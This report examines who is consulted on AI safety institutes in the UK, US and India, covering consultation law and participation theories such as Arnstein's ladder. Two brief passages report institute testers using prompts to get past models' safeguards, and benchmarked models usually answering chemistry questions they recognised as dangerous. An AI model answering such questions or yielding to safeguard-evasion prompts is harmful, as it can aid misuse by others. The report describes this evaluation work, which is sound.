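# Multi-stakeholder consultation on AI safety institutes: who is consulted and how much it changes

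## What AI safety institutes are and what it means to consult on one

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises government, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada and France followed in 2024, and India in January 2025.

Governments that set up or reshape an AI safety institute often ask outside stakeholders for their views. Stakeholders are people or organisations that affect the decision, are affected by it, or claim to speak for those who are. In a multi-stakeholder consultation, a government asks several kinds of stakeholder for views but makes the decision itself. An AI company, a university laboratory, a trade union and a digital rights group might all answer the same request, each wanting a somewhat different institute.

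### What the institutes do

In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that safety evaluations were central to all three. A safety evaluation gives an AI model tasks related to serious harm to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Early British tests checked whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out long sequences of actions on their own. The testers also tried to use prompts to get past the models' safeguards.

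For example, in October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) developed in partnership with the US institute. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They were right about half the time, and they usually answered even questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous.

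Araujo and colleagues list three functions besides testing, which are research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly practical, such as the UK institute's work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards work produces guidelines that companies may follow, such as the American draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models. Cooperation covers dealings with industry, universities and foreign institutes. Not every institute performs all these functions. Japan's announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to draw on other countries' evaluations.

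Advising government is part of all this work. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, counts informing policymakers in the UK and allied governments among its main tasks. In November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

### What they usually lack

An AI safety institute usually cannot refuse a licence, fine a company or demand its records, as a regulator can. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the new body was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. It would also not certify systems as safe.

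The institute therefore sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them. In autumn 2026, the White House reportedly asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal right to model access among ten gaps in the British approach. Ministers had already proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill in October that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

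The American position is similar. An executive order of June 2026 offers companies a voluntary way to give the government early access to certain models, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the order expressly says this should not be read as a licensing requirement. The US institute instead works through agreements with developers. In 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

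The definition includes "usually" mainly because of the European Union, whose AI Office does much of what a safety institute does but also enforces the EU's AI Act. The office can investigate infringements, request information from companies and apply sanctions, as Sridhar (2024) noted in *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*.

Observers disagree about whether the lack of power is a defect. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in it because the early institutes stayed small and expert and avoided the political fights that regulation brings. Sridhar thought that voluntary standards were much the same as self-regulation, because companies decide which standards suit them and the decision moves out of public view. Both may be right, but an institute that cannot compel access needs the companies' goodwill to do its main job. This gives a large developer leverage that no charity or trade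 union has, whatever any of them writes in reply to a consultation.

### The Indian, UK and US institutes

India's minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). His ministry, MeitY, had consulted on the idea beforehand. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, and has kept its original name. It follows a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office works through research bodies, universities and companies that join as partners and take up projects (IndiaAI, *India Takes the Lead*, 2025).

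In November 2023, between a wider consultation on AI regulation and its official reply, the UK government turned an existing taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It now appears to be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, although its website still listed the old department at the end of November 2026.

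The US government also announced its institute in November 2023, and then invited outside organisations to join as members. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The latest name fits an order by President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at the space agency NASA.

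### The decisions a consultation could affect

The largest decision is whether to have an institute at all. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the Indian government to bring stakeholders together to discuss this seven months before it announced its institute. A government that consults only after founding an institute has already made that decision, but it can still take advice on the remit, powers, host, board and partners, budget and research priorities.

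The remit settles which harms the institute looks at. The British remit was broad at first and covered bias, privacy and effects on democracy as well as weapons and loss of human control. The institute focused more on security after it was renamed, a change that techUK, an industry association, summarised in *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The American remit has changed more. The tasks that NIST lists under *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Because a remit can always change, views that a government ignored at the founding may get a hearing later, as may views that it accepted but a new government dropped.

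As discussed above, the open question about an institute's powers is whether companies must hand over models or may decline. The choice of host also matters, because it affects how an institute works and settles, at least on paper, whom its staff answer to. NIST develops standards that private companies adopt voluntarily, and an institute inside it starts with that way of working. Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story run by ABC News, said that officials at the US institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the institute's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

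The same story put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The UK institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A consultation that secures a wide remit for an institute without affecting its budget may achieve little.

The choice of board members and partners determines whose judgement an institute hears every month after a consultation has closed. The British advisory board includes people from national security and machine learning, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Under the Indian model, partners carry out projects themselves, so the choice of partners largely decides what the institute does.

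Research priorities are the most detailed of these decisions, and DualChem is a small example of how outsiders take part in them. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the partnership grew out of the company's early contact with the US institute. Scale then asked which area of national security to start with, and the government picked chemistry.

### The forms that consultation takes

Governments and others use at least seven forms, which differ in who gets in and in how much work they demand.

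| Form | Who takes part | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Open call | Anyone who answers a published request | Written views by a deadline, often on set questions |
| Invited meeting | People whom the government picks | Attendance and spoken views, sometimes a questionnaire |
| Third-party roundtable | People whom a think tank, law firm or trade body picks | Discussion, which the organiser writes up |
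| Parliamentary inquiry | Witnesses before a committee, and people who send it written evidence | Evidence on the public record, and answers to members' questions |
| Membership consortium | Organisations that join | Continuing work by their staff, often in task groups |
| Advisory committee | A few experts whom the government appoints | Advice at intervals over months or years |
| Citizens' panel | Members of the public, whom the organiser usually draws by lot | Days of briefing and discussion, then joint recommendations |

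An open call, which in the United States often takes the form of a "request for information", can draw thousands of responses. The White House received more than 10,000 public comments before it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The US House Science Committee (2026) described the plan as incorporating that feedback, but the number of comments is not evidence that officials read them.

Invited meetings are smaller and let officials ask follow-up questions, but the officials also choose who attends. When the UK government founded its institute, it expected the institute to seek input on its first research agenda from "a broad range of partners" and to bring expert communities together to discuss the design of tests. That left the institute to decide who counted as a partner or an expert.

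The organiser of a roundtable chooses who attends, and the government may not take part. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, published an account of what seems to have been a discussion of this kind about India's institute. The participants agreed that the institute should have no regulatory powers, and several favoured a hub-and-spoke element. The government did choose a hub-and-spoke model, but it is hard to tell whether the discussion influenced that choice, since officials may have preferred the model anyway.

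A parliamentary inquiry belongs to the legislature, so it can criticise ministers, which a ministry's own consultation is unlikely to do. It also leaves a better record. *Guardrails for growth* ends with a list of the Commons committee's witnesses and the written evidence it had published, so anyone can compare what contributors asked for with what the committee recommended.

Consortium members do the most work. The National (2026) reported that the American consortium began in 2024 with about 200 partners and now has six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. In 2026 the government renamed it and redirected it towards "AI innovation and adoption" to fit the president's action plan, so organisations that had joined to work on safety now belonged to a consortium with a different purpose. Members of an advisory committee do less work and have closer contact with the institute, but there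 are very few of them. The British board had advised the taskforce that preceded the institute, and the government kept it on.

Citizens' panels are drawn by lot, so they can reach people who would never have seen the open call. Participants in the other six mostly come because they have an interest, an organisation or a reputation. But panel members need time and good briefing before they can say much about model evaluations.

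None of these forms of consultation obliges a government to do what participants recommend. The number of participants doesn't determine how much changes either, since ministers could rewrite an institute's remit after meeting a dozen people and change nothing after reading ten thousand comments. An assessment of each institute therefore has to cover both whom the government heard and what changed as a result.

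## When a government must consult and when it may choose

The British, American and Indian governments almost certainly had no legal duty to consult anyone before founding their AI safety institutes. Consultation laws in these countries mostly cover decisions that bind or harm particular people, or drafts of new legislation. An institute that tests models by agreement with their developers involves neither. Duties to consult arise if a government later wants to give its institute legal powers, and they vary a good deal between the three countries.

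### United Kingdom

English law has no general duty to consult. In *Plantagenet Alliance Ltd v The Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), a case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court reasoned that government "would grind to a halt" if every decision-maker had to consult everyone affected. It listed four situations in which a duty may arise:

- A statute requires consultation.
- The public body has promised to consult.
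- The body has an established practice of consulting on decisions of that kind.
- Failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair, which happens only in exceptional cases.

Judges interpret a government's promises to consult, and its past practice of consulting, narrowly. The Consultation Institute's *Legitimate Expectation* contrasts two rulings by the same judge. In 2021 she ordered ministers to consult on one rule in a compensation scheme for victims of crime, because a published government strategy had promised that consultation. In 2024 she found that earlier consultations on aviation emissions did not oblige ministers to consult on limiting demand for flights, because those consultations had covered different questions.

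None of the four situations seems to fit the founding of the UK institute. No statute governed it, and Britain had never set up such a body, so there was no established practice of consulting. The government had consulted on AI regulation more widely, but the aviation ruling suggests that a consultation on a related subject is not enough. The institute also took nothing away from anyone, since companies shared their models voluntarily. A clear promise to consult on the institute itself would have created a duty to consult, but ministers do not appear to have made one.

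A government that does open a formal consultation has to run it fairly. The standard comes from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), in which a judge quashed a London council's decision to close two schools because the council had not consulted parents properly. He accepted four requirements put forward by the barrister Stephen Sedley, which lawyers now call the Gunning principles:

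1. The public body consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for the proposals to let people consider them and respond intelligently.
3. It allows adequate time for this.
4. It conscientiously takes the responses into account when it makes its decision.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Haringey, another London council, had to design a new tax discount for poorer residents after central government cut the funding. It delivered a consultation document to 36,000 households and asked how to share out the loss. The document did not mention that the council could instead raise council tax, cut services or spend its reserves. The court held the consultation unlawful because residents needed to know about these alternatives and why the council had rejected them.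 But the scheme had been running for 18 months by then, and the judges declined to order a new consultation.

A consultation on a safety institute could go wrong in the same way. Suppose ministers considered letting the institute study bias as well as weapons risks, decided against it, and then asked the public only how to test for weapons risks. Respondents might complain that the government had hidden the main choice from them. They might still lose, because the courts also give ministers broad discretion over what to consult on. *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025* (Laird, 2025) describes a later round of the aviation dispute in which the High Court let the government leave out an option it had already considered and rejected.

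The Gunning principles also apply when the government consults voluntarily. The Court of Appeal stated this rule in *Coughlan*, a 1999 case about the closure of a home for disabled people. The reasons for it are much the same as those for fair consultation in general, which Lord Wilson set out in *Moseley*. He wrote that fair consultation leads to better decisions because officials receive relevant information and test it, that it spares people a sense of injustice, and that it reflects the democratic principle. People who spend a week answering a voluntary consultation have as much reason to expect officials to keep an open mind as people who answer a compulsory one.

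The rule that voluntary and compulsory consultations must meet the same standards is often repeated but not settled. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023), the Court of Appeal noted that nobody had ever properly argued the point. One judge thought it "far from obvious" that the same standards should apply, while the other two found it hard to see why they should not. The court left the matter open, so lawyers still work on the basis that the rule holds.

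In *Eveleigh*, the court decided that the Gunning principles apply only when there is a proposal to consult on. The government had surveyed disabled people before writing a national disability strategy, and about 14,000 responded. Officials called the survey part of a consultation, but there was no draft strategy to comment on at that stage. The court held that a proposal must be open enough for views to influence it and definite enough for the government to explain it. A ministry that only asks the public what a safety institute should do is therefore probably gathering information, and the Gunning principles would not apply.

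The principles usually do not apply to private meetings either. The Home Office discussed draft restrictions on protests with police bodies but not with anyone who represented protesters. In *National Council for Civil Liberties v Secretary of State* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that these discussions were not a formal consultation, so their one-sidedness did not make them unlawful. The judges described the meetings as essentially a conversation within government, a description that would not fit meetings between ministers and AI companies. But they also agreed with an earlier ruling that had allowed ministers to discuss lawyers' fees with insurers and not with the lawyers.

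A British minister can therefore probably meet five AI companies and no charities before founding an institute, and the courts will leave voters to judge the imbalance. A minister who publishes a proposal and invites views from all sides takes on more legal risk, which creates an odd incentive to consult less openly. The boundary is also unclear, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills' *Another twist in the consultation case law* noted that the court gave little guidance on which processes count as formal consultations.

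### United States

American law imposes a general duty to consult, but only on federal agencies making rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a rule must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice identifies the agency's legal authority and gives either the text of the rule or a description of the issues. The agency must then let interested people take part, usually by sending written comments, before it adopts the final version. Lawyers call this procedure notice-and-comment.

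The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, exempts "rules of agency organization, procedure, or practice", general statements of policy, and matters of agency management and personnel from notice-and-comment requirements. Setting up an institute inside NIST, choosing its director, giving it a list of tasks and renaming it all look like organisation and management. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *The Procedural and Practice Rule Exemption from the APA Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Requirements* (1992) quoted a description of the act's exceptions as "enshrouded in considerable smog". But the difficult cases tend to be procedural rules that affect outsiders' rights, and a new office with no power over anyone is an easy case. The US government is therefore consulting by choice when it publishes a request for information about its institute.

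A different law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, applies when an agency takes advice from an outside group. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that the act generally covers any committee that the president or an agency sets up, or manages and controls, if at least one member is not a federal employee. The agency must file a charter describing the committee's task and balance the members' points of view. It must also generally announce meetings, open them to the public and make the records available. The committee can only advise, and federal officials make the final decision.

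The act has wide gaps. It does not cover groups that an agency assembles to exchange facts or to hear each member's individual advice, or subcommittees that report to a parent committee and not directly to an official. Even the committees it covers can often meet in private. A congressional study cited in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Federal Advisory Committee Meetings All Too Often Closed to Public* found that 71% of meetings in fiscal year 2014 were closed. President Trump also ended several committees by executive order in February 2025, according to POGO's *Federal Advisory Committees*.

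Whether the act covers the US institute's consortium would depend on how NIST uses it. If members do technical work and speak only for themselves, the consortium may well fall outside the act. If NIST controls the group and asks it for joint policy recommendations, NIST will find it hard to avoid the act's requirements of balance and openness. Agency heads and courts decide this case by case.

### India

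India has a written consultation policy that goes further than English case law, but ministries often ignore it. The Ministry of Law and Justice issued the Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy in February 2014, and *A Score Card for Pre-Legislative Consultation* (Dandekar and Vasudev, 2025) quotes its main clauses. A ministry should publish a draft law for at least 30 days, with a justification, the likely cost, and an estimate of the effects on the environment, fundamental rights and livelihoods. It should also explain the key provisions in a note in simple language. Afterwards it should put a summary of the comments on its website.

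The first of these clauses has a loophole that lets a ministry publish "at least" this background information instead of the draft. *New Policy on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of Bills*, on the blog Law and Other Things, called it an "escape route". A more serious weakness is that the policy is an internal government instruction with no statute behind it. When opposition members asked about compliance, Kiren Rijiju, then law minister, replied that every ministry had to follow the policy. But he also pointed to a parliamentary manual that left ministries room to skip consultation, according to LatestLY's *Ministries Have Sufficient Leeway to Forego Pre-Legislative Public Consultation*.

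Compliance is poor by the best-known count. Of 301 bills that the Indian government introduced in Parliament, 227 had no prior consultation, according to The Hindu. Ministries published the other 74 for comment, but at least 40 of those for less than the required 30 days, so at most 34 bills, or about 11%, met the minimum period. Deccan Herald's *Only one in four Bills by Modi government* gives the period as 2014–21 and attributes the count to independent research cited by Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of parliament, who also pointed out that the government kept no official database.

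LiveLaw's *Pre-Legislative Consultation* gave a similar proportion for the 2014 to 2019 parliament, in which 142 of 186 bills had no consultation. This is only weak confirmation because the periods overlap. Researchers can now check individual bills in Pathak's *PLCP Audit Database* (2024), which he compiled from ministry websites, newspaper notices and other records.

The policy has probably had some effect all the same. The Quint reported that the number of consultations the government published each year rose by 506% between 2014 and 2020. Follow-up is still rare. Civis, the organisation where Dandekar and Vasudev work, scores Indian consultations. The 286 in its set averaged only 1.59 out of 5 for publishing a report, a summary or the responses afterwards. One of them, on a draft technology policy in the state of Kerala, stayed open for 96 days. The state published none of the comments,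 but it released a full list when Civis filed a freedom-of-information request.

The 2014 policy covers draft laws and rules. The IndiaAI Safety Institute needed neither, because the minister announced it under an existing government programme. MeitY's consultation beforehand was therefore voluntary.

### A testing unit that later wants legal powers

Suppose a minister, or a cabinet secretary in the United States, announces a new unit to test AI models. Companies cooperate for a year, and then one refuses to hand over its latest model. The minister asks the legislature for a statute letting the unit demand access. The table shows what each country's law would require at each step. "Convention" here means a practice that people expect a government to follow but that courts do not normally enforce.

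| Step | United Kingdom | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the unit | Choice | Choice | Choice |
| Meet companies separately | Choice | Choice | Choice |
| Set up a standing group of outside advisers | Choice | Duty to balance the group and open its meetings, unless an exemption applies | Choice |
| Seek a statute on access to models | Convention, but a formal consultation must be fair | Convention, usually through hearings in Congress | Convention, with 30 days' publication under the 2014 policy |
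| Write detailed rules under the statute | Duty if the statute requires it | Duty to give notice and take comments, unless an exemption applies | Convention under the same policy, or duty if the statute requires it |

The British minister could introduce a bill without a public consultation. The Court of Appeal confirmed in the protest case that the common law imposes no general duty to consult before primary or secondary legislation. But governments often consult before a major bill, and once they publish a proposal and ask for views, the Gunning principles apply.

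Groups that want guaranteed consultation on rules made later under an Act would do best to get it written into the bill. 11KBW's *Consultation*, a post on a barristers' blog, reports a 2024 judgment that courts should be "very reluctant" to add consultation duties where a statute already sets out detailed ones.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act binds agencies but not Congress, so a firm duty to consult arises only after Congress has passed a statute. An agency that wanted to specify which models companies must submit, and how soon, would then have to propose a rule and take comments. The act lets an agency skip these steps for "good cause", for example when delay would harm the public interest, and the official guide *Reg Map* also lists an exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. A unit that tests whether models can help with weapons could try to use either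 exemption.

In India the minister should publish the draft bill for 30 days, but on the record so far, the odds are against it.

When the unit wants to use its power on a particular developer, that developer has a stronger claim to a hearing than anyone had when the unit was founded. Laird explains that under English law, a public body should normally let people make their case before it uses a power that would significantly harm them. The developer could therefore object before the unit demanded its model, unless the statute ruled this out or there was no time. A charity worried about the same model would usually have no such right.

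## The difference between being consulted and having power to decide

When an institute gives a developer a hearing before demanding its model, the developer can argue its case, but the institute still makes the decision. Anyone who responds to a consultation can likewise argue a case but not decide the outcome. An exercise counts as a consultation only if the government has not yet settled the question and commits to considering the answers.

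A ministry consults people when it asks for their views before making up its mind and keeps the power to decide. If it asks for comments after it has decided, it is only informing people, even if it calls this consultation, and if it promises to do whatever most respondents want, it has given the decision away. This definition is wider than the one English courts use because it includes open questions that a ministry asks before it has a proposal.

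Suppose a government is deciding which harms its safety institute will study. The table shows six ways it could deal with outsiders.

| Relationship | What happens | Who settles the list of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The government tells outsiders what is on the list | The government |
| Consultation | The government asks for views before it decides | The government |
| Negotiation | Each side offers something the other wants, and either can walk away | Both sides, if they reach a deal |
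| Co-decision | Officials and outsiders vote or agree under fixed rules | Both sides together |
| Delegation | The government hands the choice to outsiders, within limits | The outsiders, until the government takes the power back |
| Veto | Outsiders can block a list but cannot impose their own | The government, unless the outsiders object |

Co-decision, delegation and a veto give outsiders power to decide, because a rule makes their choice count. Negotiation is harder to classify, because its results depend on what each side can withhold.

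*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) sets out levels for moving decisions about AI from a single authority to democratic processes. At one level, participants write a policy that is ready to put into effect. This is far more work than answering a consultation, but participants don't have the final decision because the policy can still be vetoed through a process fixed in advance.

### Arnstein's ladder

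The best-known attempt to rank these relationships comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, defined participation as a redistribution of power to people whom politics and the economy had excluded. Her ladder has eight rungs, from the least power to the most:

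1. Manipulation: officials put residents on committees to win their support.
2. Therapy: officials treat the residents as the problem and try to correct their attitudes.
3. Informing: officials pass on information, with no channel for a reply.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings.
5. Placation: residents advise or hold a few seats, but officials judge whether the advice is sound.
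6. Partnership: residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone.
7. Delegated power: residents have the dominant say over a plan, through a majority of seats or a veto.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme.

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs "non-participation", the next three "tokenism" and the top three citizen power. She put consultation under tokenism because, on its own, it gives people no assurance that officials will take their views into account. Officials can count the people who came to a meeting or filled in a questionnaire, and then claim to have considered all sides.

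One of her examples is a meeting of several hundred people in New Haven, Connecticut, where residents demanded to know why they had played no part in drafting a grant proposal. The officials running the meeting responded by taking a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic, which an observer thought was a little like asking who favoured motherhood.

Arnstein's evidence includes a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents needed consumer education, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that these shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The planners then agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions. The residents influenced the decision, but they could not have insisted if the planners had disagreed. Arnstein's ladder is therefore best read as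 ranking how much influence participants are guaranteed, and a consultation low on it can still change a great deal.

She also thought that officials rarely gave up power unprompted. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities had shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those had done so because residents angrily demanded it.

### The participation spectrum

The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body, has a milder scale with five steps. According to its Australasian branch, three practitioners developed the scale, and it was launched in 1998. In the current version, IAP2 (2018) attaches a promise to each step.

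| Step | What the organisation promises the public |
|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed |
| Consult | To keep people informed, listen, acknowledge their concerns and tell them how their input influenced the decision |
| Involve | To work with people so that the options directly reflect their concerns, and tell them how their input influenced the decision |
| Collaborate | To seek people's advice on solutions and build it into the decision as far as possible |
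| Empower | To carry out what people decide |

Only the last step transfers the decision. "Collaborate" resembles Arnstein's partnership, but the organisation still judges how much of the advice it can use. In a partnership, residents could hold officials to agreed rules when they disagreed.

The promise under "consult" requires an organisation to report back, which the definition of consultation does not. Most of the Indian consultations that Civis scored would probably fail this requirement, since ministries rarely published a summary or a response. A government can keep the promise without changing anything, as long as it explains that the comments had no effect.

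IAP2 is now revising the spectrum. IAP2 (2026) asked practitioners about its proposals in a survey that closed in June, and a working group submitted final recommendations in late July. JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), written by a consultant who took part in the discussions, describes two changes that bear on consultation. "Inform" would stop being a level of participation, because one-way communication gives people no influence over a decision. "Consult" would become "providing input", partly because the word "consult" carries legal weight in many countries, including England, as the cases in the previous section show.

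### Is more power always better?

The main objection to Arnstein's ladder is that it treats each higher rung as an improvement. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, argued that the ladder confuses measuring the public's influence with approving of it. He wrote that in some settings a consultative role suits the public better than full control. Tritter and McCallum, in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, similarly thought that attending only to power undermined the process of involving users in health services. The Alan Turing Institute's *Climbing the Ladder* adds that participants may not want to make the decision, or may not be able to.

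This objection has some force for safety institutes. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, a panel of citizens would need specialist training and probably access to secret material, and its members might reasonably prefer that someone else decide. But whether an institute should also study bias or job losses depends mostly on what matters to people, and officials have no special expertise in that. The right amount of public power may therefore differ between decisions about the same institute.

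Since 2005, Bailey and Grossardt have asked audiences at public meetings and professional events which rung of Arnstein's ladder would be ideal. In *The Arnstein Gap* (2025), they reported that more than 96% of over 8,000 responses from 24 countries were for partnership, and almost none were for citizen control. When the audiences rated the participation they had actually experienced, the average at most events was between 2.8 and 3.4, roughly the "informing" rung.

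The 96% figure is probably too high for the general public. The respondents had chosen to attend a planning meeting or a conference, and "partnership" is a more attractive label than "placation" or "control". A study of a streetcar project in Kansas City, which Bailey and Grossardt also cite, found a smaller majority of 74 out of 87 respondents (85%). City officials had asked the researcher to remove the lower half of the ladder from the survey because they did not want anyone to think their government could be less than democratic.

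These results support part of the objection, since people do not seem to want as much power as they can get. The results also suggest that people want more than consultation. Arnstein herself listed several arguments against full control, including higher costs and the danger that communities would gain control without enough money to succeed, and wrote that these arguments were "not to be taken lightly".

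IAP2 holds that different levels of participation are legitimate depending on the goals, time, resources and level of concern. This is sensible advice, but a defender of the ladder can also argue that the organisation that already has the power usually chooses the level, and has an interest in the choice. Even if more participation is not always better, the ladder makes it harder to present a low level of participation as a high one. Fung granted this too, calling the ladder a useful corrective to naive enthusiasm.

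Fung's alternative separates three questions that the ladder combines: who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and how much authority their conclusions have.

Participants may be anyone who turns up, people recruited from groups that seldom attend, a random sample, unpaid citizens with a strong interest, or paid representatives of organised groups. They may just listen, state their preferences, or develop their views through briefing and discussion. If the group has to reach a joint decision, its members may bargain, deliberate, or leave the matter to technical experts.

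In Fung's account, participants' authority ranges from none to full control. At the lowest level, taking part benefits only the participants, who may learn something or feel they have done their duty. At the second level, a process can influence public opinion, as the 9/11 Commission's report did in the US. The third level is advice and consultation, where officials keep their power but commit to receiving input. At the fourth, citizens govern jointly with officials, as parents and community members do on Chicago's local school councils. At the highest level, citizens decide directly, as in a New England town meeting.

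It helps to separate how representative and well informed a process is from how much authority it has, because a process can have one without the other. For example, a randomly chosen citizens' panel that spends four days discussing AI risks may be representative and well informed but have no authority, while a closed meeting of five AI companies may determine the outcome despite representing almost nobody.

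### Four hard cases

A company whose cooperation an institute needs has no vote, but it may have more power than people who do. An institute can continue testing if a charity leaves a consultation, but if a leading developer leaves, the institute may lose access to the models it most needs to see, because that access is usually voluntary. The developer therefore has a partial veto over testing, and it may never need to make a threat because the other participants know this.

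Arnstein's account of Philadelphia shows how leverage can turn a consultation into a negotiation. The city had written a Model Cities application of more than 400 pages and wanted community leaders to endorse it. The leaders had no formal power over the application, but one of them threatened a neighbourhood protest unless residents got a couple of weeks to review it. The residents came back with a new section that replaced their weak advisory role with shared power, and the city put it into the application word for word.

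An AI developer's leverage is limited because the developer may value the tests, or fear that refusing them will push ministers to legislate. A legal power to inspect companies, of the kind British ministers have proposed, would also weaken that leverage. Until such a power exists, calling both a developer and a digital rights group "consulted stakeholders" hides a large difference in their power. The developer's informal power could also lead to capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests it is meant to oversee.

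A board member without a vote is still only being consulted. The member sees papers early, hears officials' reasons and can object before a decision is final. These are advantages over answering an open call, but the board can ignore the objection. Even a vote may not give a member power to decide. Arnstein classed some voting seats as placation because officials and their allies held the majority and could outvote the residents every time. Under one proposal to reserve 20% of representation in India's institute for civil society, those representatives could also be outvoted in any body that decides by simple majority.

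Voting rules can matter more than the number of seats. In Philadelphia the residents' organisation won only five of eleven seats on the policy committee. But the committee's agency had to settle its differences with the residents before sending any plan to the city council, which gave them a veto at that stage. They also received more than $20,000 a month to pay for their own planners and organisers. Federal law still allowed the city council to reject the final plan. Anyone assessing a seat on an institute's board, or a place in a consortium such as NIST's, would need to know what its holder can block, what funding comes with it and who can overrule the decision.

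A duty to publish reasons for rejecting advice also leaves the decision with the government, but it makes rejection politically harder. If a minister has to explain in public why an institute will not study job losses, the explanation may sound weak, and opposition politicians or journalists can use it. Fung distinguishes this kind of influence, which works through public opinion, from authority. The duty is most useful when officials have to answer each main recommendation separately and someone outside the ministry checks the answers. If officials can meet the duty with a general paragraph about "balancing a range of views", they can write it after deciding on other grounds.

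The last case is a body whose agenda someone else has set. Its members may have binding votes but little power, because the important choices were made before they arrived. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds, four of them proposed for the white half of the neighbourhood and two for the black half. A city official gave a long technical explanation that most of the residents did not understand, and they then endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that a fairer split was affordable.

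Surveys can narrow the agenda in the same way. Arnstein described poor mothers who repeatedly told researchers that they wanted playgrounds. They did not know that free prepaid health insurance was possible, so they had asked for something small that they might get. The Haringey residents had a similar problem when they were asked how to share out a cut but not whether to avoid it. For this reason, *Democratic AI is Possible* ranks two powers above making binding decisions. One is starting a decision process automatically, without waiting for the authority to call one. The other is "metagovernance", or deciding how decisions will be made. A binding vote on which chemistry questions an institute should ask first may be worth less than an advisory say in whether it should study weapons at all.

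### Two experiments in stronger participation

In most consultations, the government drafts and the public comments. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, gave members of the US public a larger role by having them help write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. In a collective dialogue, a moderator briefs participants online and asks open questions. Participants answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers. Because nobody can read hundreds of replies, software estimates how each person would have voted on the answers they didn't see.

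The researchers ran the whole process once for each topic, with 1,500 to 1,600 people each time:

1. A first group of 250 to 300 people learned about the topic and gave their views.
2. Software picked out the answers with the strongest support across demographic groups, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, turned them into draft clauses.
3. Experts suggested corrections.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people reviewed the revised guidelines.
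5. A final group of 1,000 voted on each clause and on the whole text.

Each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 in recruitment. Overall support was 75% for the medical guidelines, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on war. Each set had at least 70% support in every age, religious, racial, educational and political group the researchers measured. The vaccine result is the most striking because the researchers chose that topic to test whether the method could find agreement on a divisive subject.

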